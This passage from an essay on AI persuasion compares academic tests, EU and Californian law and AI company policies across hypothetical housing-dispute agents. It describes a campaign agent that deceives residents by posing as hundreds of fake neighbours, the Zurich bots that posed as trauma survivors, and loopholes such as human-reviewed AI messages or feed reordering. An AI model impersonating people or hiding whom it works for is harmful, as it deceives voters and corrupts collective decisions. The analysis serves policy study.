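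People would still disagree about whether the company had followed the rules. McKenna gives the example of a health agency that uses persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine. Even if everyone agreed that such systems should make only true claims, people who distrusted the vaccine would deny that the agency's claims were true. But people accept election results and court rulings they think are wrong if they trust the procedure and have a chance to change the rules later. These conditions are harder to meet for a billion people in many countries with no common legislature than for one city.

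Democratic control still comes closest to answering the objection, because it gives the people affected some collective authority over what they see. It fails if the government in power can adjust the mix of views, because that government would then have the same conflict of interest as a city council that promoted its own plan.

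## What tests and laws have been proposed, and how do they judge the same cases?

A legislature that wanted to limit automated influence would need a test that someone could apply to a real system with the evidence available. Researchers have proposed several tests, and the European Union, some American states and the AI companies already have rules. The two-sided agent satisfies nearly all of these tests and rules, and the campaign agent fails most of them. The results for the one-sided agent vary. The Zurich bots, which angered many people by posing as trauma survivors, break surprisingly few of the laws.

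### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion. An outcome harm is a bad result of being persuaded. For example, an AI might use good arguments to get someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harms as easily as manipulation can. A process harm is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves, which manipulation causes even when the decision turns out well.

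AI companies have mostly tried to prevent bad outcomes, for example by stopping their models from encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, think companies should also look at the process of persuasion, because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories, for instance, may help one user but harm another who is underweight. They list six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by how likely each is to harm the process. The examples here apply their list to the housing dispute.

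| Mechanism | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Software poses as a parent on Elm Street |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | A post warns that the whole street will disapprove of a "no" vote |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | A chatbot says it feels hurt by the resident's doubts |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | A chatbot flatters the resident before bringing up the plan |
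| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | A list of "key facts" leaves out every point against the plan |
| Personalisation | Lower | Parents get the arguments about schools |

The campaign agent uses the first mechanism constantly and probably the second too. El-Sayed and colleagues say an AI can't exert true peer pressure because it can't belong to anyone's peer group, so they list a weaker version in which it tells people what others think. The campaign agent gets around this limit by posing as several hundred neighbours, who appear to be the person's peer group.

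The company's two agents use only personalisation, so they get the same low rating. The list covers what a system does to the person it is talking to, and the one-sided agent does not talk to supporters of the plan.

The ranking is also hard to apply to an AI that wins by making a large number of claims, as the one that beat champion debaters did, because El-Sayed and colleagues count providing relevant facts as rational persuasion. They do say that arguments in jargon the listener can't follow are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. One could say the same of making more claims than anyone could check, though they don't.

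### Can software recognise manipulation?

El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to test models on volunteers, hire people to try to provoke manipulative responses from the models, and train other models to flag manipulative text. In one test the researchers were developing, a model tries to persuade people to download a harmless fake virus.

Klenk doubts that anyone can detect manipulation from text alone. "You promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why the speaker said it. This seems right about the campaign agent's arguments. An auditor could read them all without finding a false sentence, and would learn much more from the software's record of which messages it dropped after a bad poll.

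Klenk proposes three sets of questions for designers who want to avoid manipulating people. The conceptual questions come first because how designers define manipulation affects what they build. If manipulation is hidden influence, the company should add a label. If it is pressure, the company should limit how often the agent posts. If it is indifference to reasons, neither a label nor a limit will be enough, and the company has to change what the software optimises.

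What users consider manipulative is an empirical question, and early studies suggest that the answer varies with the context. But designers can't simply adopt their users' opinions, because an AI system might persuade its users that covert influence is fine.

At the design stage, developers could train the system on people's ratings of its output. Klenk warns that people are not very good at spotting manipulation, and that a system can go wrong after release, as Microsoft's Tay chatbot did when it learned from its users. Someone therefore has to keep checking the system.

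Klenk's questions would help a company that wanted to behave well, or whose regulators had given it a reason to. They would do little to restrain the campaign group, which does not want to avoid manipulation.

### Asking questions instead of nudging

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about AI that nudges people through most of their daily decisions, even with good intentions. If one shopper sees a health warning on a fizzy drink and another doesn't, they have no shared experience from which to argue publicly about it. The one-sided agent creates this problem in the housing dispute, since supporters don't know what opponents are seeing. Koralus also argues that societies correct their mistakes when many people try different things and learn from the results, as they do in science and markets. If one system guides everyone based on the same picture of the world,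 people have fewer chances to discover that the picture is wrong.

Koralus would prefer AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject, then helps them reach a view they can defend. A student may never find out what the tutor thinks. A change of mind can be a person's own even if somebody else's question prompted it, because the person answers the question using their own judgement. Koralus calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. It is a state in which a judgement would survive any of an appropriate range of further questions.

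This gives a usable test. The campaign agent in the earlier example with ten points about the plan fails it, because it left a newcomer 94% confident and that confidence would fall to 20% as soon as somebody asked about the six missing points. An opponent who moved from 2% to 20% after hearing the other side has nothing more to learn from the ten points, so that change passes. Supporters still at 94% also hold a view that wouldn't survive questioning, and the one-sided agent has chosen not to question them.

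Asking questions doesn't guarantee good intentions. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular today. The question may lead them to order something they wouldn't choose on reflection. A campaign could ask residents only where their children will live if rents keep rising. Even an honest tutor's views influence which questions the tutor asks.

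Koralus therefore wants users to own and control their AI systems, keep their thinking private, and choose among sets of questions that different communities have developed. This would take power away from the company that runs the housing network. It might also let members of an echo chamber choose questions written by their own side.

The proposal is mostly untested. Koralus cites experiments in which an AI debunked conspiracy theories as an early sign that it is feasible. But the researchers had told that AI which conclusion to argue for, while a tutor is supposed to leave the conclusion to the student.

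### Manipulation as theft

Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but he is more cautious about creating a legal right. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) says the moral right can rest on either of two foundations. A follower of Kant would say that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. Someone who cares only about welfare would say that it replaces the choice of the person affected, who usually knows most about their own life, with the choice of an outsider who knows less.

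A law against all manipulation might be so vague that people couldn't tell what it prohibited, or so broad that it covered ordinary salesmanship. Sunstein would start with the worst practices, especially those that resemble theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

The campaign agent probably violates the moral right, but it doesn't fit this starting list very well. It takes no money, and although it takes up the time of residents who argue with invented neighbours, few courts would treat that as theft. The larger harm is the loss of a fair vote, which belongs to the whole city and is much harder to value than a subscription fee. Sunstein's approach starts with harms that can be proved in court, but it leaves the political cases for later.

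### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under Article 5(1)(a), the ban applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
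3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The campaign agent meets the first two conditions, because its fake neighbours are a deliberate deception. It probably also meets the third, which requires only an objective, because the group designed the agent to change votes.

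The fourth is much harder to prove. In the earlier example of a close vote, the campaign converted 504 of 50,400 opponents. A statistician might show that about that many people switched because of the campaign, but could not identify which ones. Because the Act also protects groups, a court might accept statistical evidence if the effect were large enough to detect.

The requirement of significant harm may be an even bigger obstacle to applying the ban. The Act's preamble specifically mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. A homeowner might claim that the new apartments had lowered the value of their house, but a renter could reply that the apartments had also lowered rents. The preamble's list is not exhaustive, so a court could decide that corrupting a vote is itself a significant harm. Without such a ruling, the ban would probably not apply to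 the campaign agent.

The company's two agents use none of the banned techniques. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act in the summer of 2026, added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It added no comparable ban on political influence.

### What the EU requires people to disclose

Article 50 of the Act, which mostly took effect on 2 August 2026, is more useful against invented neighbours. Developers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with an AI. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. AI-generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark. Systems on the market before August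 had until 2 December 2026 to add this mark, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include bots on social networks among the systems that must be identified as AI. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Under the guidelines, the campaign agent would have to label its accounts as AI and name the group behind them. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

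The campaign group could get round these duties by hiring staff to read and send each message. The European Commission says that people need not be told about AI-written replies if humans have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main participants in the conversation. Hiring staff would slow the campaign and cost money, but residents would still be reading arguments written by software and sent under an invented name.

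Another exception covers AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's, which wouldn't work if participants were told they were hearing an AI. The Zurich experiment ended before Article 50 took effect, but a similar one today might qualify for this exception. The researchers would still have to follow data protection law and the ethical standards of their field.

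The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, depends less on the technology. It covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, including at the local level, whether a campaign spreads them itself or pays someone else to. Each advertisement needs a label, the name of its sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount spent. Online advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions.

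The campaign agent breaks the labelling rules. The two-sided agent probably isn't political advertising, because the company did not design it to affect the result. Whether the one-sided agent's posts are political advertising depends on the company's motive. If the company wants the plan to pass, they are, and guessing which residents oppose the plan in order to target them is probably illegal. If it only wants opponents to understand renters, the same posts may fall outside the regulation.

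Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU instead of complying with the regulation. This took away two of the main ways honest campaigns reach voters, but it did not affect groups that pose as invented neighbours.

### California's law on bots

A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

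This seems to describe the campaign agent, but the group could argue that the agent deceived residents only about who was talking, since everything it said about the plan was true. A prosecutor could answer that "I live on Elm Street and I'm voting yes" is part of the content, and is false. The prosecutor has the better argument, but a law against fake voters shouldn't depend on that argument.

The Zurich researchers were not selling anything or trying to influence an election, so the Californian law would not cover their bots, even though the bots' false claims were more personal than most of the campaign agent's.

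### The free-speech objection

Free-speech law protects political opinion, including anonymous opinion, more strongly than any other kind of speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. A supporter of the housing plan who fears an employer or a landlord may have an equally good reason to stay anonymous. A rule against bots could force such people to identify themselves if their opponents reported them as bots and they had to prove otherwise.

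The best reply is that a bot label removes very little of this protection. It can reveal that software is speaking without identifying the operator, who can still make every argument. Requirements to name the sponsor go further, but the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political advertising in 2010, partly because voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them. European law openly weighs the interests on each side. For example, the European Union defends its new bans on abusive images as justified limits on expression because they are closely tailored to the harm.

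A law that required the company to treat both sides equally would be much harder to defend. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In 2024 it said that a social network's choices about which posts to include in a feed can also be protected expression, though it left open how far this applies to software that only follows users' behaviour. The company may therefore have a constitutional right to run the one-sided agent in the United States.

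One can object that a newspaper's readers know its politics, while residents can't see that their neighbours are getting a different feed. That is a good argument for making the company disclose its choice of audience, but a weaker one for letting officials decide what a balanced feed contains, since they might favour the plan themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

AI companies can forbid uses that a government can't. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference and impersonation. Anthropic had a similarly broad rule until September 2025, when it narrowed its ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Both companies prohibit covert influence operations and say they investigate and ban the accounts behind them.

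Anthropic's policy would let an honest campaign publish the same labelled arguments for the plan to everyone, but OpenAI's would not. Anthropic's rule fits better with the view that open advocacy is a normal part of politics. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply and keeps one side from using AI to hold far more conversations than the other. OpenAI's policy has mattered more since April 2025, when the company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its safety framework and said it would address it through rules like these.

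The companies also publish standards for their models' own answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to have no hidden agenda. It allows persuasive political text for a general audience but not text designed to manipulate a particular person or group. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, a standard close to the publicity test.

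*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its models for even-handedness with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI asked about each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and another model checked the answers for faults such as offering a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, which could still mean up to 100,000 in every billion answers.

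Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, for example for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A model is used to grade whether the two answers are equally thorough and engage with the request equally. Two of Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95%, and the company released the test so others could run it.

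These tests measure the model, but the campaign agent's bias comes from the people using it. An even-handed model would write equally strong cases for and against the plan if asked, but the group would ask only for the case in favor. To enforce their usage policies, the companies have to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which they can't do for open-source models.

### The same four cases

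The table assumes that the city is in the EU for the European rules and in California for the Californian one. It treats the Zurich bots as if the researchers were running them today.

| Test or rule | Two-sided agent | One-sided agent | Campaign agent | Zurich bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process harm | Low risk | Low risk | High risk | High risk |
| Indifference to reasons | Passes | Depends why supporters get nothing | Fails | Fails |
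| Philosophy tutor | Mostly passes | Fails supporters | Fails | Fails |
| Publicity test | Passes | Depends on the reason given | Fails | Fails |
| Manipulation as theft | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU ban on manipulation | Allowed | Allowed | Probably escapes | Probably escapes |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Complies | Complies | Breaks it | May be exempt as research |
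| EU political advertising rules | Probably not covered | Depends on motive | Breaks them | Not covered |
| California's bot law | Complies | Complies | Probably breaks it | Not covered |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Probably allowed | Banned if it is campaigning | Banned | Banned |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Probably allowed | Banned if it targets voters | Banned | Banned |

The campaign agent may escape the one law written specifically against manipulative AI, even though it breaks more modest rules about labels. A missing label is easy to prove, but to use the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show that a deception changed someone's decision and that the decision led to serious harm. That strict standard makes sense for a law with such large fines, because regulators could use a vaguer one to punish ordinary persuasion. But political influence usually does harm through many small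 changes that nobody can trace.

The Zurich bots do badly on every moral test except the one based on theft, and the laws barely apply to them. Legislators wrote the rules on bots and advertising mainly to protect voters and customers, not people arguing on a forum. The exemption for research makes sense if universities reliably protect the people they study, but the Zurich case suggests they don't always do so.

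The tests give different results for the one-sided agent because they examine different things. El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking considers only the people who receive the posts, here the plan's opponents, who get honest, labelled arguments. Koralus's standard also applies to the plan's supporters, whose views nobody has questioned. Several of the other rules depend on why the company chose this audience, which outsiders would find hard to prove. Evidence of the motive might come from internal messages, or from the next local dispute if the company again sent arguments only to the side it wanted to weaken.

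### What the rules miss

Suppose the campaign group switches to the repaired version of its agent, whose openly labelled accounts send only true arguments for the plan. Suppose it also publishes its spending and builds no profiles. The group would then comply with the EU's disclosure rules and California's law, and nobody could prove that it had harmed any particular resident. Anthropic's policy would probably allow the campaign too. Only OpenAI's broad ban on campaigning would clearly prevent it, but the group could use another company's model.

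The defence that this is just an ordinary campaign, which free societies allow, is strong if both sides can afford one. But some of the laws that keep campaigns roughly equal assume that persuading people is expensive. Suppose a city of 100,000 residents lets each side spend €50,000. If paid canvassers cost €10 per conversation, that buys 5,000 conversations. If an AI costs five cents per conversation, it buys a million, or ten for each resident. The spending limit would no longer do much to limit the amount of persuasion.

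American cities have even less control over this. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a $250 limit on contributions to ballot-measure committees in Berkeley, California, after opponents of rent control challenged it. A city could require the campaign to disclose its donors, but it probably couldn't stop one rich donor from paying for all million conversations.

The AI Act's high-risk category could cover the repaired campaign agent, because it includes AI systems whose makers intend them to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Those makers will have to assess risks, keep records and allow human oversight, even if regulators haven't proved that the system harmed anyone. However, the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties concern how a campaign builds and supervises its system, so a campaign could meet them with an agent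 that argues for only one side.

The company could avoid most of these rules by closing its AI account and reordering the posts in people's feeds instead. It could move residents' own arguments for the plan to the top of opponents' feeds and leave supporters' feeds alone. No AI would write anything or talk to anyone, and the European Commission says the duty to disclose interactive AI does not cover recommender systems. Other EU rules require platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and require those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections. A local network is far too small for the second requirement, and it might satisfy the first with a general explanation that the feed "promotes understanding between neighbours", without telling supporters that only opponents' feeds had been changed.
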